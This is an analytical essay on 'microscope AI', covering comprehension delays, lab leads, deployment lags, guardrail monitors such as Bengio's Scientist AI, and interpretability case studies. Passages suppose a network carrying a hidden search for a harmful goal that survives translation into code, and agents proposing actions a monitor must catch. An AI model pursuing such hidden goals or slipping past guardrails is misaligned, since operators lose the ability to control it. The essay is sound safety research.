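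David Dalrymple, a safety researcher usually known as davidad, thinks people can probably understand a whole world model, meaning a description of how some part of the world works. If a network has learned more than people can take in, they can discard the rest and still have a model good enough to use. He doesn't think this is likely to work for policies, which choose actions, so understanding alone may not be enough to prepare them in advance. The rules of Go are a very simple world model, but the best way to play is far beyond what any person understands.

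For world models, davidad would have knowledge pass through human minds before it had any large effect on the world, though he wouldn't put people in the fastest loops of real-time action. For policies, he would use model checking, in which a computer proves that a policy has some property, such as never entering a dangerous state. The proof would cover the entire network, including the parts that people can't interpret. People would need to understand the program that verifies the proof, but not the policy.

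ACAS X illustrates this distinction well. Its engineers understood their model of flight and chose the penalties for different outcomes, but nobody could grasp the resulting policy, which had millions of entries. Many people who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised that it can be best to delay the alert when the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude. A short wait may show which aircraft will end up higher, so the system avoids an instruction that it would have to reverse. People could understand this once they had seen it, but they hadn't thought of it themselves.

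People can get a good policy without understanding all of it by taking a world model they do understand, stating what they want, and having a computer calculate the policy by a method with no hidden goals. Microscope AI could supply the world model. This seems the most promising version of the reply to the argument from speed, because the time-critical part needs neither a person nor the original network.

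It works best for small problems, however. If each variable is divided into ten steps, five variables give 100,000 states and ten variables give 10 billion. ACAS X is manageable partly because its engineers could reduce all the horizontal motion to one countdown. A war or an attack on a large computer network can't be summarized that way. Developers might then have to train a neural network to find the policy, and the system would again act in ways people don't understand. Davidad's model checking might make such a policy safe enough, but its safety would come from the proof, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

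### When derived software is the model again

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's hope of turning a network into readable code that is faithful to the model, unlike the output of methods that only approximate what a network does in particular cases. Suppose researchers manage this for a model that can run a power grid, and the operators install the code. If the model contained a search for some harmful goal, a faithful translation contains the same search. People have a better chance of finding it in readable code, but if they miss it, the operators will be running it on the grid.

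Boniol and colleagues give a harmless example of such a change of form. They rewrote the ACAS Xu tables as decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that share common branches. The diagrams gave the same instruction as the tables for every listed state. That is very useful if the tables are good, but the diagrams would also contain any bad instruction in the tables.

The water company's program is at the other extreme. It contains one fact from the model, and engineers have tested that fact on real pipes. Even if the model had dangerous goals, it is hard to see how those goals could get into a program that only closes valves when the pressure falls in a certain way.

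Neither Olah nor Hubinger said where between these extremes a program becomes a deployed model. A reasonable test is to ask what the program could do if the model it came from were as bad as possible. If engineers copied a model's decisions for 5,000 kinds of grid failure without knowing the reasons for them, a harmful decision for one rare failure could easily go unnoticed. The danger would be smaller if the engineers allowed the program only a few mild actions, as with ACAS X, which can only choose from a short list of instructions to pilots. It would be greater if the program could form new plans while it ran.

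The reply therefore offers less than it first seems to. Copying a model closely can keep nearly all of its skill, but people keep the safety of microscope AI only if they use just what they have understood. For valves and boilers, what they understand may be enough. Where the skill lies in thousands of subtle judgements, they will have to give up some skill or some safety.

### Facts that nobody has until the day

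ACAS X can respond to an aircraft whose position wasn't known in advance because its engineers knew that position and speed would matter, gave it sensors to measure them, and calculated an answer for each combination. A prepared response can therefore depend on facts measured when the software runs, as long as people knew beforehand which facts to measure and what to do about them.

Software prepared in advance can fail when nobody planned for an important fact. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented this by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but its rules didn't allow for that. Engineers later changed the rules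 to cover this situation.

The designers of ACAS X tried to solve the problem more generally by allowing for many different responses from pilots. But their model of the airspace didn't include approaches to parallel runways, so in the 2012 simulations ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS to aircraft making those approaches. Extra alerts are only a nuisance, but a similar gap elsewhere might be fatal.

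Prepared responses also go out of date. TCAS relies on assumptions about air traffic that were reasonable in the 1990s. As traffic increased, it gave more unnecessary alerts, and in some situations over 80 percent of its alerts came during normal, safe procedures.

Some missing facts are easy to fill in. A health ministry can decide years ahead that it will close schools if a new disease kills more than a certain share of infected children. When the disease arrives, doctors count the deaths, and nobody has to study an AI model. Other measurements are harder to use because they mean little without further understanding. A laboratory might read the genes of a new virus within a day but not know whether a strange mutation makes an existing drug useless. If the only way to find out is to train a model on new data and study it, the whole comprehension delay happens during the emergency.

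A cautious default can give people time to understand a problem. Stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall, and power grids disconnect faulty lines, without anyone first working out the cause. But this only helps when stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

### Opponents who adapt to the rule

Opponents, unlike accidents, look for weaknesses in a rule. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) studied a mild version of this problem in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft's pilot makes independent choices, including the worst possible ones, instead of assuming that the aircraft flies straight. They proved that, from suitable starting positions, a pilot can always avoid a collision.

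The proof depends on a limit to how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre. Cleaveland and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible against a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. They also proved only that a safe response exists, not that ACAS X always picks it. Still, the result is encouraging because it means people can sometimes prepare for every move an opponent could make, without predicting which one it will be.

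Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the same idea when they argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. A proof holds however clever the opponent is, but only for the moves it describes. Engineers can write down the physical limits on how an aircraft climbs, but they can't list everything a clever attacker might do to a hospital, which includes bribing a nurse.

People can also aim a rule at something an opponent can hardly avoid doing. A thief may get into a bank's systems in countless ways, but has to move the money out to profit. If the bank delays every large transfer to a new account by a day, the delay applies however the thief got in. The thief can switch to many small transfers, but that takes longer and gives the bank more chances to notice.

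Suppose each rule works for a time *L* before the opponent gets around it, and the defenders then need a time *R* to replace it, where *R* is *E* + *U* + *B* for the new rule. The share of the time for which they have a working rule is:

*L* / (*L* + *R*)

If a rule lasts 60 days and its replacement takes 20, the defenders are protected 75 percent of the time. If the opponent starts using fast agents and gets around each rule in 2 days, that share falls to about 9 percent, although the defenders are working as fast as before.

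The defenders could do much better by preparing several rules in advance. Ten teams that each take 20 days per rule could together produce a new one every 2 days, which would keep up with the opponent, but only if they can start before they see the next attack. If each new rule depends on what the opponent has just done, nine of the ten teams have nothing to work on, and the defenders still have to wait 20 days.

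## The view that a lead or a mixed strategy makes slow study enough

Defenders who need 20 days to replace a rule will do badly against an opponent who gets around it in 2. Some people accept this but don't think it rules out microscope AI. In Hubinger's account of Olah's views, a developer far enough ahead could study its models for a while before any fast rival caught up. Others would keep the most powerful models from acting but let more limited AI systems handle urgent tasks.

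### What a lead could buy

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the first argument requires that interpretability tools be really good and that the largest coalition of AI developers have a strong lead over the next largest. The coalition might then be able to keep using only microscopes for long enough to work out how to align agents, which means getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend. Or it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could resist it.

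If the aim is to align agents, the coalition needs microscopes only temporarily. It studies its models, learns how training gives them goals, and then builds agents it has good reason to trust. This works only if it finishes the study before its lead runs out. Gaining a decisive advantage would probably take longer, because the coalition would also have to turn its new knowledge into something like better chips or weapons, and factories take years to build. Olah's argument includes no estimate of how long either would take.

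### How long a lead lasts

A lead is how many months of progress one developer is ahead of the next. Suppose two developers have equal resources, neither uses AI to speed up its research, and each would normally make a month's progress in a month. The leader then adds a step to every research cycle, in which its researchers study the latest model before continuing. The rival skips this step and keeps its normal pace whatever the leader does.

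Let *c* be the time that understanding adds, as a fraction of the original cycle. If a cycle used to take four months and understanding adds one, *c* is 0.25. The leader now makes 1/(1 + *c*) months of progress per month, so its lead shrinks by *c*/(1 + *c*) each month. A lead of *L* months is gone after a time *T*:

*T* = *L*(1 + *c*)/*c*

With a lead of six months, *T* is 12 months if understanding doubles the length of each cycle (*c* = 1) and 30 months if it lengthens each cycle by a quarter (*c* = 0.25).

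The leader gets no more study out of 30 months than out of 12. It spends a share *c*/(1 + *c*) of its time on understanding, which comes to exactly *L* over the whole of *T*. Half of 12 months is six months, and so is a fifth of 30. On these assumptions, a six-month lead allows six months of study, however the leader spreads it out.

That is probably too little to learn how to align agents. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less hopeful. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

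The leader might not have to stop to study, because one team could train the next microscope while another studied the last. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study a related choice, how a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab gives safety research more computing power by diverting it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the model's main case, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller.

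Those percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The more useful point is that a lab can give up revenue, rather than its lead, to study its models. But computing power alone can't produce understanding, since people have to do some of the thinking. If a lab trains models faster than its researchers can understand them, it will be ahead in models but not in usable knowledge, and only a lead in usable knowledge helps a microscope developer.

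### How far ahead the leaders are

Measured leads are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The gap seems wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The true leads may be longer, because these comparisons cover only public models and labs may reach the same scores earlier in private.

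Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, even if no one paused to study anything. These trends are too short to put much weight on, but they don't suggest that a developer can rely on keeping a lead.

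A single company has an even smaller lead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on an index of general ability, with Google close behind. The argument in Hubinger's account is about a coalition, however, and all the American companies together would have a larger lead. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To use that lead, they would all have to slow down together, which competing firms are unlikely to do unless a law or an agreement binds them. An international agreement not to deploy agents would go further and remove the fast rivals. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies have asked for tools to control the pace of development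 internationally.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that measuring the American advantage in months understates it, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the assumption of equal resources is badly wrong. A leader that lengthens each cycle by 25% would still make about 1.5 months of progress per month (1.9/1.25), and its lead would grow. Even if studying its models doubled the length of each cycle, a six-month lead would last ten years.

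Parrack is defending slower development, though, not microscope AI. Part of the extra speed comes from running more AI researchers, which a developer that only studied its models couldn't do. Parrack also warns that a rival could wipe out much of the lead overnight by stealing a model, or by distilling it, which means training a new model on its outputs. A microscope developer is just as exposed to theft but safer from distillation, since a model that never answers questions gives rivals no outputs to copy.

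The rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. A lead would then last longer than the formula predicts.

### When rivals let AI do the research

The assumption that matters most is that neither side uses AI to speed up its research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis,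 and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

To include this in the calculation, let *r* be the leader's speed before it adds any study and *a* the rival's speed, both compared with one month of progress per month. The lead then lasts:

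*T* = *L* / (*a* − *r*/(1 + *c*))

If the leader is at least as fast as the rival even with the study included, the lead never runs out. For a six-month lead, the results are:

| Assumption | Understanding adds a quarter | Understanding doubles the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed (*r* = 1, *a* = 1) | 30 months | 12 months |
| Leader has more computing power (*r* = 1.9, *a* = 1) | Never runs out | 120 months |
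| Rival uses agents (*r* = 1, *a* = 2) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Both (*r* = 1.9, *a* = 2) | 12.5 months | about 6 months |

In the third row, the lead would last only six months even if understanding took no time. Most of the leader's loss comes from refusing to use agents for research, and little from the study itself, so faster interpretability tools wouldn't preserve the lead. A speed-up of 2 may be too high for a rival, since METR measured one of the leading companies and a company further behind has weaker agents. With a speed-up of 1.4 and understanding that adds a quarter, the lead lasts 10 months.

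Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI-driven research will become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced quickly. Both reward great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and a lab can test whether a new method trains a better model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

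Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, can keep speeding up AI research over many rounds of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the same chance above 50 percent and thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not.

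If Patel and Kokotajlo are right, a rival's agents might soon make its research ten times as fast. A leader that used no agents, and whose study made each cycle 25% longer, would then lose a six-month lead in about three weeks. Olah's argument is much stronger under Erdil's forecast, which leaves more years to improve interpretability or form a coalition. But that forecast doesn't help a lone company much, since even the acceleration METR has already measured could erase a six-month lead in less than a year.

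### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic recently delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, not to adopt microscope AI. Amodei called the delay very substantial in such a close race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers must slow down enough to steer safely.

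Lifland reports, however, that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic held up one training run while its other research continued, so it lost far less than six weeks of progress. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered if it had lost anything, since it might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to work on later stages anyway.

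A delay of two or three days is disappointing for anyone who hoped to postpone dangerous AI, but it gives some support to Olah's argument, because it suggests that a developer can spend six weeks on safety work at one stage without falling six weeks behind. The delay is short only because research continues at nearly full speed with the help of AI, and a developer that used only microscope AI would not have that help.

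Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this kind of rule a deployment lag, because researchers may use only models that are at least a certain age. It resembles a comprehension delay, except that the model goes to work when the wait is over. The AI Futures Project's model gives the following median delays if the rule stays in force throughout AI's takeoff:

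| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone is delayed more because the developer waits again for each new AI model. Gould and Bostock, who used the same group's forecasting model, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

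A developer that waited alone could still lose its lead. A delay of 126 days is longer than the 93-day gap Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models. The 14-day wait would use up about 15 percent of a 93-day lead, and two weeks is enough for some safety tests but not for a thorough study of what a model knows. Stronger measures give more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they think even that most likely isn't enough.

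### Limited AI for urgent work

A deployment lag is already a mixed strategy, since people can study the newest model while an older one does the work. The other mixed strategy is to use microscopes for slow work, such as science and long-term planning, and give urgent work to AI systems that can do very little else.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defends the second half of this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he wants people to build AI that lacks at least one of the three. He calls such systems tool AI, using the term more broadly than Karnofsky did. A self-driving car acts autonomously but would qualify because it can only drive. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) similarly describes advanced AI as a collection of services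 with bounded tasks, instead of one general agent.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has no goals of its own. It forms theories to explain what it observes and answers questions with probabilities. One of its uses is as a guardrail for an agent: the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. No person has to approve the action, so the guardrail can work at machine speed.

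The guardrail's limit on the chance of harm has to be very low if the agent takes many actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If every action came close to the limit, we should expect about one serious harm a day. The guardrail also has to assess the rare dangerous actions correctly, even when a capable agent proposes something nobody has seen before.

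Neither Aguirre nor Bengio proposes microscope AI. A Scientist AI answers questions, so in Olah's terms it is closer to a tool. Combining their proposals with microscope AI is an inference from their work and from Hubinger's suggestion that people could use a microscope's knowledge to build other systems safely.

In a mixed strategy for treating diabetes, researchers might spend three years studying a model trained on medical records and learn why some patients' blood sugar falls dangerously at night. Meanwhile, a small trained network in each patient's insulin pump would adjust the dose every few minutes. Unlike a program that engineers write from a finding they understand, the network would pick each dose for reasons nobody knows exactly. Its safety would come from a separate circuit that caps the dose and from its inability to do anything except pump insulin.

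### What the mixed strategy gives up

Under a mixed strategy, people can say only that the most powerful model never acts, and they have to rely on the limits placed on the others. This matters little for the insulin pump, because the cap would prevent most of the harm that even the worst possible network could do, though the pump might still give too little insulin. It matters much more with Bengio's guardrail, because the agent behind it may be general and powerful, and safety then depends on another AI model's estimates.

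Limits also make a system less useful. The loss is small when a task has a short list of good actions, as with the pump, but large when a task is both urgent and broad. In a trade negotiation where the other side's agents make a new offer every minute, a good reply might depend on law, shipping costs and the other government's politics. A narrow system would miss most of this, and the offer would be gone by the time people had studied a microscope AI. The problem is worse when the other side's general agents are attacking.

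Commercial pressure also remains, because a firm with a working limited system can usually earn more by loosening the limits a little, and each step may look harmless. A ban on deploying powerful models is fairly easy to state and check, but a rule that deployed systems must be "narrow" leaves room for years of argument about what counts as narrow. Aguirre's approach therefore needs regulators who can measure generality and autonomy, and firms will have a strong incentive to dispute the measurements.

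The mixed strategy doesn't require a long lead. A company can use limited AI for urgent work and keep its most capable model switched off, whatever its rivals do. It falls behind only in work that needs the most capable model immediately, but AI research may be such work. Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer would lose months by using a slightly older model for its research, but one that allows only narrow systems would lose most of the acceleration that METR found.

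## Can scientific benefits wait for human understanding?

Delay hurts AI research badly because a lab can test many of its ideas within days on computers it already has. Most other sciences are slower because researchers have to grow cells, build instruments or follow patients for years, and a more capable AI model doesn't make cells divide faster. If experiments set the pace, spending a few months studying a model would hardly matter, and microscope AI would lose little in these sciences, where it looks most useful.

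This argument is mostly right for medicine as it works today. It is much weaker for mathematics, and faster laboratories may be weakening it in biology too.

### How much a period of study adds

Let *W* be the time that a piece of research takes without a microscope. The comprehension delay is *E* + *U*, as before. If all other work has to stop while people study the model, the research takes longer by a factor of:

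1 + (*E* + *U*)/*W*

If researchers spend six months studying a model before starting a ten-year drug programme, the programme takes 5 percent longer. But if an AI system finds a mathematical result in a week and mathematicians spend a year understanding it before anyone uses it, the wait to use it is 53 times as long.

The 5 percent could be too high, because researchers can go on studying the model while patients take the drug in a trial, without delaying the programme. It could also be too low, because research often goes in rounds, with each experiment building on the last. If the programme has five rounds, and researchers stop for six months before each one to study a newly trained model, they add two and a half years, or 25 percent.

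### What limits science besides intelligence

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of what would slow down a very capable AI. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, then lists five things that would still hold it back.

One limit on scientific progress is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better model could predict them only slightly further ahead. People also impose limits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that nothing can get around.

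Amodei writes that in biology, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human experiments often take years, or decades if they aim to learn about long-term effects. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay, puts even more weight on such limits. It argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical, not computational, and that biologists lack the high-quality data that a superintelligent AI would need.

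Amodei draws a different conclusion from all this, which seems to favour waiting. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. They lacked the idea, rather than the result of a slow experiment. When progress depends on a missing idea, the time people need to understand it adds directly to the total.

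CRISPR still supports the case for microscope AI. The relevant facts were already in the scientific literature, and a model trained on that literature might have connected them. Even if biologists had needed five years to extract the idea from the model, they would have had it 20 years sooner. Slow microscope AI can be far better than no AI, and the argument from speed shows only that it is worse than an AI that does the research itself.

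But that gap could be very large. Amodei's forecast depends on a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He stresses that he doesn't mean AI that merely analyses data. People using microscope AI would have to do all of that work themselves, so his figure of 50 to 100 years of progress isn't a fair estimate of what microscope AI could deliver.

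His forecast also changes the arithmetic of delay. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he argues that about two would have been enough. For very effective drugs, he expects delays of around a year from start to finish. The same six months of study then weighs much more heavily:

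| Research | Time without study | Study | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year drug programme | 10 years | 6 months | 5% |
| Very effective drug, on Amodei's forecast | 1 year | 6 months | 50% |
| mRNA vaccines for COVID | 9 months | 6 months | 67% |
| Mathematical result found by AI | 1 week | 1 year | 5,200% |

Understanding might also save time later. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. If six months of work with microscope AI led chemists to such a drug, a trial of 2,000 patients could shrink to 500, and doctors might finish recruiting more than six months sooner. Nobody has yet shown that microscope AI can do this.

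### What people have learned from inside models

Waiting only makes sense if studying the model produces new knowledge. Segerie objected in 2023 that it hardly ever had. He cited *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, which identified many concepts inside DeepMind's chess program that human players already had. He added that Go players learn by watching programs play, not by studying their internals.

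The best answer so far also comes from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players didn't have. Each position on the board produces a long list of numbers, *z*, inside the network. They represented a concept as another list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered, and required that at every step *t*:

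*v* · *z*(preferred line, *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse line, *t*)

In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present in the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 percent of the rest because these didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit human games. At those rates, fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests, and a computer can do all of this filtering before anyone studies the results.

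Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each tried 12 to 16 puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 percent) afterward. The player who improved most went from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

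The study is small and has no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have led the players to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do that anyway. The method also doesn't describe a concept in words. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, much as Segerie said Go players do, but the researchers had used the program's internals to choose which moves to show them. Because somebody had to run AlphaZero to get those moves, this isn't microscope AI in the strict sense. The study does suggest that expert humans can learn some superhuman knowledge, and that they can learn part of it from a few dozen examples.

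Chess has the advantage that a strong program can check the answers. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) chose an area of physics in which people already knew much of the theory. They trained small networks on data about 3,363 atomic nuclei. Each network had to use the numbers of protons and neutrons to predict properties such as the binding energy, the energy needed to pull the nucleus apart.

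Physicists have had a formula for this since 1935. It treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid whose energy depends mainly on its volume, with corrections for its surface, the repulsion between protons, any imbalance between protons and neutrons, and whether the particles can form pairs. When Kitouni and colleagues looked at the main patterns inside a network, one closely matched the volume term and another matched the pairing term. A third had a staircase shape that the formula doesn't predict but that resembles a correction from the shell model, a later theory that earned its developers a Nobel Prize in 1963.

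They also turned two of the network's internal patterns into a new formula. Its typical error was about 4,600 keV (a unit of energy), compared with 8,000 for the 1935 formula, though physicists also have more accurate versions of the old formula. The new one contains a sine wave and an exponential whose physical meaning is unclear, and they admit it is harder to interpret. So the theory they could understand was one they already had, and they couldn't explain the formula that made better predictions. They also found the familiar terms partly by comparing the network's patterns with known ones, so a physicist in 1930 might not have recognized the same staircase.

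The strongest claim to a new discovery is in medicine. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on DNA, including loose fragments from blood. With a further network on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire investigated how it did so. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, and Goodfire expected to find the same. Instead, nine internal features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the fragments.

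Goodfire then built a simple statistical test that used only fragment lengths and didn't need Pleiades. The company developed the test on data from 81 people and tried it on 25 others from a separate study. The test scored 0.78, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. Tests based on methylation alone scored 0.55. Combining fragment length with the older signals raised the score to 0.84.

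Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that can be adapted to many tasks). That may be premature. With only 25 people, the plausible range for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.95. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data was collected rather than the disease. According to the trade publication GEN, Prima Mente is now running studies that follow people over time. Those will take far longer than reading the model's features, so in this case experiments determine the timeline, and a few extra months of interpretability work would make little difference.

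Segerie was right about the state of the field in 2023, but his objection is now slightly too strong. The new knowledge amounts to some chess ideas and a promising blood signal that still needs confirmation.

### When the model doesn't contain the answer

Waiting won't fix the cause of some disappointing results. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. He extracted more than 107,000 features and found a lot of organized biological knowledge, such as which proteins interact and which genes belong to the same process, but little about which genes control which others. Even when he included several tissues, his test for this control succeeded for only 5 of 48 transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off.

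In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov checked the models' internal connections against experiments in which biologists had turned down particular genes. The connections gave the right direction of change 56.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The models had learned which genes tend to be active together, which is useful for prediction but isn't enough to show a drug developer which one to block.

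Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, think this is a general problem. They cite an experiment in which models learned to predict planets' orbits accurately without learning Newton's laws. They argue that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and that researchers can't extract an explanation that training never produced. They want developers to build models around reusable mechanisms from the start. If they are right, a longer comprehension delay won't help in these cases, and scientists will have to run experiments or train a different kind of model.

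Even when a model contains something new, people may not recognise it. AMIR Lab's *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* describes a method for tracing a protein model's calculations. The lab found groups of features that respond to the active sites of enzymes, and saw most of one such group switch off when a mutation destroyed a protein's function. Biologists could already name most of these things. As AMIR Lab points out, current biological knowledge limits which features anyone can interpret, so the method works worst for the unknown mechanisms that would be most valuable.

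AI can speed up the interpretation of a model's features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests using language models to label the features of Boltz-1, which predicts protein structures. A preliminary filter that needs little computation reduced the number of features the language model had to examine for each interpretable one it found by a factor of about 4.4, but kept only just over half of the interpretable features. A team in a hurry would probably accept that loss, but a team looking for one unusual mechanism might miss it.

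### Faster laboratories

The argument that experiments set the pace depends on experiments staying slow, and some are speeding up. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports on a project in which an OpenAI model designed experiments, a robot-run laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next ones. According to *Scott Fraser*, a piece by the research organisation Biohub about one of its scientists, new technology already lets experimental work move as fast as the AI. That is an insider's optimistic view, but measurement has become much cheaper. The first human genome cost about $3 billion to sequence, and OpenAI puts the price today at a few hundred dollars.

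Suppose a robot laboratory takes a week for each round of experiments and needs 20 rounds to find a good way of making a protein. An AI system that chooses each round's experiments by itself finishes in 20 weeks. If people instead train a new model on each round's results and study it for four weeks before the next round, the project takes 96 weeks, because the 19 pauses between rounds add 76 weeks. The pauses take up most of this project, whereas a single four-week pause would hardly matter in a ten-year programme.

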